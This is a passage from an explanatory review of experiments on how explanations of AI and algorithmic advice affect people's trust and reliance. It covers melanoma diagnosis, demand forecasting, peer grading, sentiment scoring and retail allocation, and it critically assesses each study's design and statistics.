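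With feature weights, it was much more common for participants to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong. This happened in 18 of 31 cases. In eight of the 18, participants admitted that they had no strong view and deferred to the AI. In six, they found the explanation agreeable. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation but followed the prediction anyway, so people do not always override the AI when they notice a mismatch.

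Some people changed their own criteria when the system's did not match. One participant saw the prediction "professor" next to highlighted medical words, concluded that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted both the prediction and the reasons. Others had trouble forming a view because the highlights led them to skim the coloured words rather than read the biography.

In all 23 cases where the AI had been wrong about both similar people in the examples, its current prediction was wrong too. Participants gave the right answer in 20 of them.

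Feature weights that nearly cancelled out for and against a prediction were also a warning sign. By the study's counts, this was true of 41 of the 78 wrong predictions but only 23 of the 130 correct ones. Seeing it should have lowered a participant's estimate of the chance that the AI was right from 62.5 to 36 per cent. But few participants remarked on this pattern. They argued about individual weights, although the pattern could have helped them more, and they got only 9 of those 41 cases right.

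Chen and colleagues describe their numbers as exploratory. Thinking aloud probably made participants study the explanations more closely than they otherwise would have. Participants were also poor judges of what helped them, since seven of the eleven who preferred feature weights did better with examples.

### Experts who share a system's reasons

Doctors have firmer criteria than someone guessing a stranger's income, so a mismatch with the system's criteria might matter more to them. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review by Asan and colleagues that identifies alignment with clinical reasoning as a central influence on clinicians' trust in AI. It also cites a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, in which explanations could raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

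In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) measured how closely doctors' reasons for a diagnosis matched an AI's. Their AI distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles (nevi). It searches an image for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. The features it displays are therefore the ones that determine its diagnosis.

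The study had 116 participants, nearly all of them dermatologists. In the first round, they diagnosed images without the AI's help and chose their reasons from the same list of features. They saw the images again with the AI's diagnoses in the second round, and with both its diagnoses and its reasons in the third. The rounds were at least two weeks apart. In the last two, participants also rated their trust in each of the AI's diagnoses from 1 to 10.

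The researchers scored the overlap between a clinician's reasons and the AI's from 0 to 1, with a formula equivalent to the F-score in the Amsterdam study. The average was 0.27, compared with 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same image. The AI's reasons differed from a clinician's about as much as a colleague's would. A doctor who rejected every diagnosis with unfamiliar reasons would therefore also have to reject most of her colleagues' diagnoses.

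When a clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, trust rose very slightly with the overlap in their reasons (a correlation of 0.087). In the round where the AI gave no reasons, the correlation was −0.05 and not significant, as expected if clinicians had to see the reasons to react to them. The correlation was stronger when both diagnosed melanoma (0.23) and slightly negative when both diagnosed a nevus (−0.10).

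Chanda and colleagues suspect that one label explains their results for nevi. The AI's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. It had learned this label largely from one dermatologist who used it for most nevi, and many participants did not agree with it. That could explain the lack of a positive correlation between shared reasons and trust, but not why clinicians who shared more of the AI's reasons trusted it slightly less.

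Clinicians' trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the AI's diagnosis than on whether they agreed with its reasons. Trust averaged 7.55 when they agreed with the diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not. This difference corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5, based on the published confidence intervals.

The researchers calculated the overlap correlations only for cases in which clinician and AI agreed on the diagnosis. This was sensible, because disagreement about the diagnosis would otherwise have obscured any relationship with overlap, but it means the study cannot show whether unfamiliar reasons make doctors reject correct diagnoses. On average, trust was about 17.5 per cent higher in the round with reasons, while accuracy rose only from 72.3 to 73.2 per cent. The round with reasons came last for everyone, so some of the extra trust may have come from growing used to the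 AI.

A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists. The AI was more accurate than in the earlier study and displayed only its highest-confidence reason. The dermatologists' accuracy was 79.9 per cent when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7 per cent when they also saw the reason. The difference was significant, but the dermatologists again completed the round with reasons after the round without them.

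The eye trackers counted fixations, brief pauses of the gaze on one spot. Without reasons, dermatologists made 14.2 fixations per image on average when they agreed with the AI and 19.6 when they disagreed. With reasons, the figures were 16.7 and 22.7. Dermatologists evidently looked harder when they disagreed with a diagnosis, whether or not they could see the reasons for it, though difficult images could also have caused both the disagreement and the extra fixations. The researchers did not measure trust or overlap in reasons this time, so the follow-up does not settle how much shared reasons matter.

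### Disagreements about facts, relevance and values

The birdwatcher can disagree with the app about the facts, about which facts are relevant, or about what a good answer would be. She would need different information to resolve each kind of disagreement.

If the app registered the legs as pale because of bright sunlight, but she clearly saw that they were dark, the conflict is about a fact, and she can check it by looking again. If she is right, the app's answer is based on a mistake. She then has a strong reason to doubt the answer, though it could still be correct by luck or because of other features.

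In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) showed some participants the information about the situation that the recommender had used, and showed others a one-sentence explanation of its recommendation. Both groups agreed with the recommender equally often in their final decisions, but people who saw the information about the situation were less inclined to over-rely on it and better at identifying the conditions in which it made mistakes. The data for that group came from earlier experiments, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, it makes sense that people who know the facts can notice when a recommendation is based on incorrect ones.

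Disagreements about relevance are harder to settle. The birdwatcher may accept that the wingtips are long but doubt that this matters. Looking at the bird again won't help her, because she needs to know how well wingtips and leg colour each predict the species. Many of the objections that Chen and colleagues recorded were about relevance, and some concerned the exact size of a weight. The researchers point out that people may know one feature matters more than another without being able to quantify the difference. So someone who thinks a bar on a chart is too long often has little basis for saying how long it should be.

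She could also assess the bird exactly as the app does and still have reason to reject its answer. Suppose the app always names the likelier species, but she is collecting records for a conservation survey and would rather leave an entry blank than risk a wrong name. An accuracy of 70 per cent may be too low for her survey, even if it is good for the app's purpose. If she rejects the app's answer for this reason, she is not under-relying on it by her own standard, even if the answer was correct.

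It can be hard to tell a disagreement about values from one about relevance. Some of Chen and colleagues' participants discounted income predictions when the explanation gave gender a high weight, because they knew that AI models can be biased. They may have thought that gender made the prediction less accurate, or that it was wrong to judge people by it. Men earn more than women on average in the United States, so gender does help to predict income, and someone who objects to using it on principle will probably reject some correct predictions. Rejecting them is a mistake if the task is only to guess what a stranger earns, but the same person could have good reason to reject even an accurate prediction if it decided who got a loan. Researchers could separate the two motives by asking participants whether they would still object if they knew that gender made the predictions more accurate.

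## When the method looks too simple

People can accept every fact and feature a system uses and still reject its advice because the method seems too simple. Suppose a shop's software predicts sales of 700 units of a product next week, and the manager learns that this is just the average of the last ten weeks. She doesn't object to using past sales, but she expected something cleverer and now doubts the forecast. An average can be a poor forecast or the best one possible, depending on how sales vary over time.

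Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) tested this reaction in *The risk of algorithm transparency*. They gave everyone the same advice, the best available for the task, and varied what they said about the method behind it. The research grew out of a spare-parts tool they had developed for an equipment manufacturer. The company showed its planners how the tool worked, expecting them to follow its recommendations more closely. The planners liked the explanation, but nobody knew whether it had changed what they did.

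### Choosing spare parts in class

The researchers first asked 450 undergraduates in an operations management class about algorithms that help with management decisions. About 94 per cent wanted such advice, and about 94 per cent wanted to know how the algorithm worked.

The same class then chose spare parts for bicycle repairs. In each of 15 rounds, a repair would need exactly one of 15 parts. The students knew each part's weight and how likely the repair was to need it, and could take as many parts as a weight limit allowed. Everyone saw the algorithm's selection, but only some received an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

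The algorithm divides each part's probability by its weight, then takes the parts with the highest ratios for as long as they fit. Here is an invented example with three parts:

| Part | Chance that the repair needs it | Weight | Chance per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 12% | 2 kg | 6% |
| Tyre | 15% | 3 kg | 5% |
| Pedal | 8% | 2 kg | 4% |

With a limit of 5 kg, the algorithm takes the chain and the tyre, which gives a 27 per cent chance of having the right part, the best possible. With a limit of 3 kg, it takes the chain and has no room for anything else, although the tyre alone would be better. So a student who understood the rule had some reason to doubt it. But in the rounds the class played, the algorithm always found the best selection, so changing that selection could not improve a student's chances.

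The working paper *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 541 students. Those without an explanation adopted the full selection 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for those with one, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (approximate 95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 13). Students who had read the explanation also rated the algorithm's technical competence lower (5.3 out of 7, against 5.7) and did not find the algorithm any easier to understand.

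The group without the explanation had 303 students, and the group with it had 238. If a coin toss had decided each student's group, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100 times. The way the researchers formed the groups may therefore have contributed to the difference in results.

### The same forecasts with different explanations

In *Keep It Mystic?*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2020) reported a similar result for forecasting. People who read an explanation of a simple, optimal algorithm understood it better, but they valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts.

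The next experiment added a complicated method for comparison. The 509 online participants saw line charts of demand for ten products over ten periods and forecast each product's demand in the eleventh. Afterward, they learned that an algorithm had made forecasts too. Some participants learned nothing more about it. Others read that it averaged the past ten periods, and saw the formula applied to an example. The rest read that it was a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, trained on 100,000 similar demand histories, and received the calculations needed to reproduce its forecast.

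All participants then saw the same ten forecasts and could revise their own. They earned up to ten cents per product for accuracy. The researchers admitted only people who answered questions about the task correctly on the first attempt, which excluded 626 applicants, so confusion about the instructions is unlikely to explain the results.

To measure how much people used the advice, the researchers calculated the weight on advice:

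Weight on advice = (first forecast − final forecast) ÷ (first forecast − advice)

For example, if the shop manager first forecasts 900 units, receives advice of 700 and settles on 850, the weight is (900 − 850) ÷ (900 − 700) = 0.25. The researchers counted values below 0 as 0 and those above 1 as 1, then averaged each person's weights over the ten products.

| | No explanation | Explained average | Explained neural network |
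|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Weight on advice | 49% | 37% | 56% |
| Decisions that ignored the advice | 23% | 42% | 20% |
| Decisions that adopted it fully | 19% | 17% | 28% |
| Average error of final forecasts, in units | 111 | 135 | 107 |

People used the average least, although they understood it best. With it, their final forecasts had an error 21 per cent larger than that of people who received no explanation. Most of the change came from people ignoring the advice altogether. The share of decisions in which they did so nearly doubled, while the share in which they fully adopted the advice hardly changed.

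The neural network explanation raised the weight on advice by about six percentage points, although the forecasts were the same. Accuracy also rose, but not significantly.

Under-reliance was common in all three groups. The algorithm's forecasts had an average error of 66 units, so even people who knew nothing about the method could have cut their error by about 40 per cent by copying them. People who had the averaging method explained to them relied on the forecasts even less, and their error was about twice that of the advice they had received.

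### Why the average was the best forecast

The researchers generated each product's demand by adding random variation to a constant level. In such a series, a high figure in one period gives no information about the next. The best forecast is the constant level, and the best estimate of that level is the average of all the observations, because random highs and lows partly cancel out.

Suppose a product has an average demand of 1,000 units and a standard deviation of 300, meaning that demand in a single period typically differs from the average by about 300 units. If the manager estimates average demand from the latest period alone, her estimate also has a standard deviation of 300. Averaging ten periods reduces this to 300 ÷ √10, or about 95, which makes her estimate more than three times as precise. A more elaborate method could not improve on it without further information.

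Participants in this experiment did not know that demand was constant apart from random variation. They saw ten points joined by a line, and such a line often seems to rise or fall. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which people saw patterns in random fluctuations and projected them into the future.

Rejecting an average would have been right if demand really had been growing. If it had risen steadily from 500 to 950 units over ten periods, for example, the next figure would be about 1,000, but the average of the ten would be only 725. Someone who thought she saw growth therefore had a sensible reason to doubt the method, even though she was wrong about the growth. Like the birdwatcher with her app, she needed to know more about the task to tell whether the system or her own view was mistaken.

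People may also have thought that they had already averaged by eye, so the algorithm had nothing to add. The experiment did not test this, but people who read about the average did expect the algorithm's recommendations to be less valuable. They rated them 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 among people given no explanation. In the researchers' analysis, this lower opinion accounted for part of the fall in use.

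### Too simple lowers use, but too complex does not

People who read an explanation also rated the method's complexity for the task on a scale from 1 (much less complex than appropriate) to 7 (much more complex than appropriate), where 4 meant appropriate. The averaging method received 3.0 and the neural network 4.6.

Haubitz and colleagues found what they call a plateau when they compared these ratings with the weight people gave the advice. The weight was about 15 percentage points lower for each step below 4. Above 4, the line was nearly flat, rising by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points per step. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +5 points per step, so judging a method too complex is unlikely to have lowered its use nearly as much as judging it too simple.

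Once the researchers took these judgements into account, the method people had read about no longer made a significant difference. The few people who thought the neural network was too simple also tended to discount its advice.

This is a correlation, however, because the researchers could randomly assign explanations but not people's opinions of them. They also asked for the ratings after people had made their final forecasts. Someone who had ignored the advice for another reason may have justified that choice by calling the method too simple.

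The plateau is good news for a company that has to explain a complicated method that works well. It is less reassuring for users, who seem not to penalise needless complexity. Impressive-sounding calculations led people in this experiment to use good advice more, but the calculations would have sounded just as impressive if the advice had been bad.

### Explaining the task as well as the method

In a second experiment, Lehmann and colleagues told everyone at the start that each product's demand fluctuated randomly around a constant level. They kept the explained average but replaced the neural network with a method that fitted a straight line to past demand and checked whether its slope was statistically significant. The advice was again the same for everyone.

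This time, explaining the average did not reduce its use overall, and all three groups gave the advice similar weight. Mean error was 121 units for people who read about the average and 118 for those who read nothing about the method, which was not a significant difference. People also considered the complexity of the two explained methods about equally appropriate. Individuals who still thought their method too simple used its advice less, so the plateau appeared again.

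This is probably because people now had the fact they needed to judge the method. If sales vary randomly around a steady level, averaging them makes sense. Knowing this even seems to have helped people who read nothing about the algorithm. They rated their understanding of it at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 3.7 in the first experiment, perhaps because they could guess what a sensible method would do.

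An explanation for the shop manager that covered both the task and the method might read: "Sales of this product have no clear trend, so the forecast is the average of the last ten weeks." She could then check the claim about the trend and decide whether the method follows from it. The shop should only tell her this if it has checked that the claim is true, because if sales are growing, the explanation would make a bad forecast look well founded.

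The second experiment tests this idea imperfectly, because it took place 16 months after the first, with different people, and gave everyone the information about demand. To isolate the effect of that information, the researchers would have had to give it to a random half of the participants. The information also did not make people use good advice fully. Those who read nothing about the method had an average error of 111 units in the first experiment and 118 in the second, so the information seems to have removed the harm done by explaining the average without making forecasts more accurate in general.

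The second experiment also changed the researchers' main conclusion. In the 2021 working paper, which covers the classroom study and only the first forecasting experiment, Haubitz and colleagues concluded that the effect of transparency depended on the algorithm's complexity. Explaining a simple algorithm reduced its use, while explaining a complex one increased it. They had already found the plateau but treated it as an additional finding. By 2022, they had seen that explaining the same average did not reduce its use when people knew the demand pattern, and they concluded that what matters is whether a person considers the method too simple for the task. A manager who read only the working paper might hide a simple method or replace it with a complicated one, when it might be enough to explain why the simple method fits.

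### Explanations after a disappointing grade

The forecasters could not check the advice when they received it, but people often have their own idea of the right result. For instance, a student may think her essay deserves a good grade. If the system gives her a lower one, she has a reason to look closely at how it works.

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) describes an experiment in an online course where learners graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for graders who were unusually strict, lenient or unreliable. Each of 103 learners also graded her own essay, which showed what grade she expected. Kizilcec counted her expectation as violated if the grade she gave herself was more than two points above the one she received.

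The researcher randomly assigned learners to one of three levels of information:

- Low: the grade, with a sentence saying that it came from peers.
- Medium: the grade, with a short account of how the algorithm corrected for the graders' bias and accuracy.
- High: the same account, plus the original peer grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

Learners then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and whether they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec combined the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

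| Information | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the grading significantly less than the others did when given low or high information, but there was practically no difference with medium information. The amount of information did not significantly affect trust among learners who received about the grade they expected. Kizilcec suggests that people look at explanations more carefully when a result surprises them, which would also help explain why studies that ignore expectations disagree about the effects of transparency.

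The extra detail may have confused people, because they said they understood the grading less well with high information than with medium. It may also have drawn their attention back to the grade they were unhappy about. A learner who saw generous peer grades and then a lower adjusted grade would have had a specific number to resent.

The results are less certain than they appear in the table because each group of disappointed learners was small. The published statistics imply about 20 in the low-information group and 15 in the high-information group. If half of the medium-information group was also disappointed, a rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the rise in trust from low to medium and about 0.03 for the fall from medium to high. So the evidence that too much detail reduced trust is somewhat stronger than the evidence that a short explanation increased it.

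Higher trust was also not necessarily more accurate. A disappointed learner might have overrated her essay, or her peers might have graded it badly, and the experiment cannot show which because it had no independent grade for each essay. The short explanation also presented the adjustment as a correction for bias, which may have reassured people whether or not the correction worked for them.

### When a simple method really is crude

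Springer and Whittaker studied a method with much more serious limits than the average. Their "E-meter" estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. It had learned how 600 words related to mood from 6,249 diary-like entries by 164 people, and it added up the values of the words it recognised, regardless of context.

In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 41 people wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience while a gauge showed the system's estimate of how positive the writing was. Some also saw each word coloured by how positive or negative the system rated it. Afterwards, participants used seven-point scales to rate how positive their writing was, how positive the system had scored it, and how accurate the system was. The gap between the first two ratings measured how far the system had violated their expectations.

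Let *V* be this gap, and let *T* be 1 for people who saw coloured words and 0 for everyone else. The researchers' model is:

Perceived accuracy = 6.991 − 1.736*V* − 1.406*T* + 1.057*VT*

It gives these estimates:

| Gap between the user's rating and the system's | Gauge only | Gauge and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Seeing the individual words made the system look less accurate when its overall estimate was right and more accurate when the estimate was far off. The effect reversed when the estimate was off by about 1.3 points. Springer and Whittaker found that people whose expectations had been met began to notice mistakes about individual words, while some who had received a poor estimate were reassured that the system was at least doing something sensible.

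People know their own feelings better than the system does, so the gap between what they reported and what it estimated is a reasonable measure of its error. The correlation between this error and perceived accuracy was −0.90 with the gauge alone, but −0.18 and not significant with coloured words. The explanation therefore seems to have weakened the link between how accurate people thought the system was and how accurate it had been. This is the opposite of the improvement in calibration that Cramer and colleagues hoped to find in their art recommender.

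The people who marked the system down may have had good reason to. A person may find that the overall estimate is right but see that the system treated "family" as positive when her own family experiences were painful. She then has grounds to expect mistakes in other texts. *What Are You Hiding?* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), an account of the same experiment, reports that the accuracy ratings covered both the gauge and the highlighting. So a lower rating could be a reasonable judgement of the system as a whole, even after a correct estimate.

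Some objections were sound, but others were not. One participant correctly complained that the system had counted "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled". In interviews for *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), other people objected that the system treated the word "I" as slightly negative. They thought it should be neutral, but this criterion was useful, if surprising, because earlier research has linked frequent use of "I" with low mood.

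In an experiment in the same paper, 74 people used both versions. Before trying them, they expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, 37 people preferred each version. About a quarter of those who chose the gauge alone said that it took the context of their writing into account. Both versions used the same word-by-word method, which ignored context, but hiding it had allowed these people to imagine a better one.

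Showing them the coloured words would have corrected a false belief, so thinking less of the simple method would have been an improvement. But in the first forecasting experiment, people thought less of a simple method that was the best available. The display lowered people's opinion in much the same way in both cases, and they needed some knowledge of the task to tell whether their opinion should fall. Most people know that "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but far fewer can recognise random variation around a steady level in a jagged line of sales figures.

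### Later forecasting experiments

Explaining a forecast can also reduce the harmful changes people make to it. Feddersen asked people to review sales forecasts for food products at Walmart. Some saw only the forecast, while others also saw the parts the algorithm added together to produce it. For Memorial Day in 2016, for example, the algorithm started from a general sales level of 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, for a total of about 70.

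People who saw these parts made fewer harmful adjustments than those who saw only the forecast. Unlike a statement that an algorithm takes an average, the parts also included information about sales, such as how much they change on Mondays and holidays. That may be why the explanation helped, but the experiment did not separate information about the task from information about the method. People were still most satisfied with the version that explained nothing, and some comments suggested that the detail could be overwhelming without training.

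*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent test of whether showing people a method changes whether they use it, though it does not directly replicate the forecasting experiments by Lehmann and colleagues. Participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, and some saw curves showing how the model used features such as temperature and time of day. Among the 180 people who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9 per cent of those who had seen the curves chose it, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who had not.

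This difference was not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out effects large enough to matter. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 18, so it includes a fall as large as the one in the classroom study. Bohlen and colleagues also told everyone that the model was wrong by 80 bicycles on average, so people could judge it without relying on how sophisticated it looked. Participants saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and they did not rate whether the model was too simple for the task. The evidence for the plateau therefore still comes from the two original experiments.

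## When users believe they can correct the system

A manager can find a forecasting method sensible and still believe she can improve its forecasts. If she has sent handbags to the same stores for years, she may know that one of them sells very little in January. When she can see that the software ignores this, correcting the forecast seems like part of her job. Sometimes the correction helps, but seeing the rules can make people overconfident that they have found a mistake.

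### Two models for stocking stores

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on employees of a large fashion company during their ordinary work. Brown's article from MIT's business school, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. The employees, called allocators, decide how many of each product to send to each store. If they send too few, the store runs out and loses sales, and if they send too many, stock sits unsold.

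For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from a model they could easily understand. It was a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales, which counts some weeks more than others. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that was much harder to understand. It had found patterns in 16 weeks of sales and in other data, such as promotions and holidays.

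Allocators accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often than the understandable model's. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the understandable one led to more stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue for stores, so the allocators were not simply rejecting a worse model. Brown reports the direction of these differences but not their size.

To find out why this happened, the researchers conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision-makers, two managers and two of the developers. They attribute it partly to "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject an understandable model's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand a complex process. They also attribute it to the influence of colleagues who had helped to develop and test the opaque model.

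### From a surprising number to an override

The interviews showed that allocators often made up stories connecting the model's inputs to its output, and overruled the model because of them. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the model averages weekly sales, with a weight of 0.5 on the latest week, 0.3 on the week before and 0.2 on the week before that. A store sold 4 bags, then 6, then 14. The model calculates 0.5 × 14 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 9.6 and recommends sending 10.

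The allocator expected about six, so ten surprises her. She looks at the rule and sees that last week's 14 bags account for seven of the ten. Then she remembers a concert near the store that week. She decides that concertgoers bought the extra bags, that this one-off increase made the model's recommendation too high, and that six is the right number.

She fully understands the arithmetic, but she doesn't know why 14 people bought a bag, and she can't find out from the rule. The concert may explain all of the rise or none of it. But because she found exactly where the large number entered the calculation, her guess about the customers feels to her like a correction of the model.

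The opaque model could have surprised her just as much, but she would have had no obvious place to look for a mistake. *Sensemaking and AI* (di Prisco and Dello Russo, 2026) distinguishes people who try to understand the reasoning behind an unexpected AI suggestion from people who blindly accept or reject it. The allocators may sometimes have accepted the opaque model's recommendations blindly.

The allocator may also never discover her mistake. If ten customers would buy a bag this week and she sends only six, all six sell and the sales record matches her prediction. Sales figures leave out the customers who found an empty shelf, so people who rely on them tend to underestimate demand. Researchers call this tendency censorship bias. In *Online Supplement to Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä examine how it relates to people cutting automated orders.

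In the example, her mistake also affects the model's next recommendation. With six sales on record, the model recommends 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4 bags for the following week. If she had sent ten bags, it would have recommended 10.4. The lower recommendation seems to confirm that the first one was too high.

### What allocators say about their overrides

Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran (2024), in *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, describe allocators at a New York fashion company they call Weave. Vendraminelli also worked on the Tapestry experiment. Weave's ten allocators distributed about 5,000 products a week among some 180 stores. Their software divided each product's stock in proportion to forecast sales, so a store expected to make 20 per cent of a product's sales would get 20 per cent of the units.

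The allocators often overrode these recommendations. One told a developer that they also considered upcoming events and recent marketing campaigns, and sometimes knew that a store would sell a product more slowly than the software predicted. When asked how to decide when to override, the allocator said, "It's a feeling you get after doing this for a while."

All of them seemed to agree that their own estimates were often better than the forecasts. They may have been right, but the study examined how developers learn from experts, not whether the overrides increased sales. Still, a feeling that comes with experience is only as reliable as the feedback that produced it, and sales records that omit lost customers are poor feedback.

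Allocators also had a stake in their corrections. The head of the team called the constant manual adjustments annoying but guessed that the allocators still had jobs because of them. An allocator with that stake may look harder for a flaw in a recommendation than someone who only wants the best number. This could look like overconfidence even if the allocator privately has doubts.

### Did hiding the rules make the difference?

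Allocators at Tapestry knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm". People who are unsure what to do often take guidance from others who seem to know more, and the allocators could reason that colleagues with the same experience would have noticed a bad model. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of this involvement and the model's opacity.

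The experiment can't separate the two effects. Suppose that hiding the rules changes acceptance by *h* percentage points and that knowing about colleagues' involvement changes it by *c*. If the effects add up, the difference between the models is *h* + *c*. A 10-point lead for the opaque model could mean that *h* is 10 and *c* is 0, or the reverse. It could even mean that *h* is −5 and *c* is 15, in which case hiding the rules would have reduced acceptance.

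The interviews are some evidence that troubleshooting had an effect, since they connect particular overrides with attempts to find fault with the rules. But they can't show how much of the difference it caused. People often don't know why they accepted or rejected something, and an allocator may find it easier to describe a flaw in a formula than to say that she trusts a colleague's work.

The models differed in other ways too. An allocator who knew that the opaque model accounted for promotions and holidays could reasonably prefer it to one that didn't. Allocators may also have thought three weeks of sales too simple a basis for the decision, as people in the forecasting experiments thought of the average of ten periods.

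Events at Weave suggest how much a model's history can matter. The allocators complained so consistently about the sales forecasts that the developers decided to build a better forecasting tool. Allocators gave them specific suggestions during development, and both they and their boss enthusiastically approved the plan. The allocators quickly adopted the finished tool. Because they had asked for it and helped to shape it, they had reasons to accept its recommendations whether or not they could follow its calculations.

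To isolate transparency, researchers would need to use one model, with the same inputs and recommendations for everyone. They could then randomly vary whether people see the rules and whether they learn that colleagues helped. Tapestry's experiment covered only two of the four combinations:

| | Colleagues' involvement not emphasised | Allocators know that colleagues helped |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules easy to follow** | Moving average | Not tested |
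| **Rules hard to follow** | Not tested | Machine-learning model |

Such an experiment would have to assign people, rather than decisions, to the four groups, because an allocator who has seen the rules for one product can't forget them for the next. A team of ten would be far too small, so researchers would probably need to recruit allocators from many companies or move the experiment out of the workplace.

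### One algorithm with different explanations

Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues tested transparency without the influence of coworkers in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024). Online participants ran an imaginary bread store and decided each day how many loaves to order before they knew the demand. In each of 30 rounds, they chose a quantity, then either kept it or adopted an algorithm's recommendation.

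Everyone who received advice got it from the same algorithm, but the researchers randomly varied what people learned about it. A "black-box" group received only general information about AI. A second group read why the algorithm made its recommendations and what it could do. A third saw a decision tree that showed, step by step, how it calculated them. A fourth received both explanations. The researchers also varied demand, which ranged from 450 to 550 loaves a day for some people and from 50 to 950 for others.

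| Share of rounds in which people adopted the recommendation | Stable demand | Variable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 40.1% | 50.1% |
| Why it recommends a quantity | 41.7% | 50.8% |
| How it calculates the quantity | 29.9% | 46.1% |
| Both explanations | 33.5% | 37.8% |

Explaining why made practically no difference to adoption. After adjustment for demand and people's initial trust in AI, showing the calculation lowered adoption by about 7 percentage points (approximate 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 14 to a rise of 1), and giving both explanations lowered it by about 9 (from a fall of 16 to a fall of 1). So the evidence is moderately strong that showing the calculation put people off, and colleagues' endorsement can't explain the effect.

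Altintas and colleagues call the cause "computational overconfidence". They argue that seeing the calculation led people to believe they could work out a more profitable order themselves, especially when demand was stable. Overconfidence is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't rule out that people thought the method too simple. The claim that the effect was stronger under stable demand has little support. The calculation alone reduced adoption more under stable demand, but the two explanations together reduced it more under variable demand, and neither difference was significant.

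Most overrides were mistakes. Only 52 of the 609 participants, including a group that received no advice, earned more than the algorithm. Always following it would have increased profits by about 3 per cent under stable demand and 27 per cent under variable demand. Participants overrode it more under stable demand, where they had less to lose.

People adopted more recommendations under variable demand than under stable demand, but afterwards they rated their trust in them lower, at 3.8 out of 7 compared with 4.8. The researchers suggest that people became more aware of their own limitations when demand was hard to predict. If so, they followed the recommendations because they trusted their own judgment even less.

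### People who overestimate themselves

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) directly studied how people's opinions of their own performance relate to their use of advice. They were interested in the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it. Their 249 participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions about the logic of short texts. For each question, they chose an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own.

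The AI was right on four of the first six questions. After those six, participants estimated how many of their own final answers were right. The researchers then grouped them by whether their estimate was too low, correct or too high.

| First six questions | Underestimated themselves | Estimated correctly | Overestimated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
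| Switched to the AI's answer when it differed | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated themselves accepted far less correct advice. They would have done much better by copying the AI, which was right 67 per cent of the time. They were also no better at resisting its mistakes, though the last row of the table is based on few cases because the AI was wrong only twice per person.

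Overconfidence may have made these people reject good advice, but rejecting good advice could also have put them in the overconfident group. Suppose two people both think they got four answers right. One accepts a correct suggestion and ends up with five, while the other rejects it and ends up with three. The first counts as underestimating herself and the second as overestimating herself, although they have the same opinion of their performance. Asking people to rate themselves on separate questions before they saw any advice could have avoided this problem.

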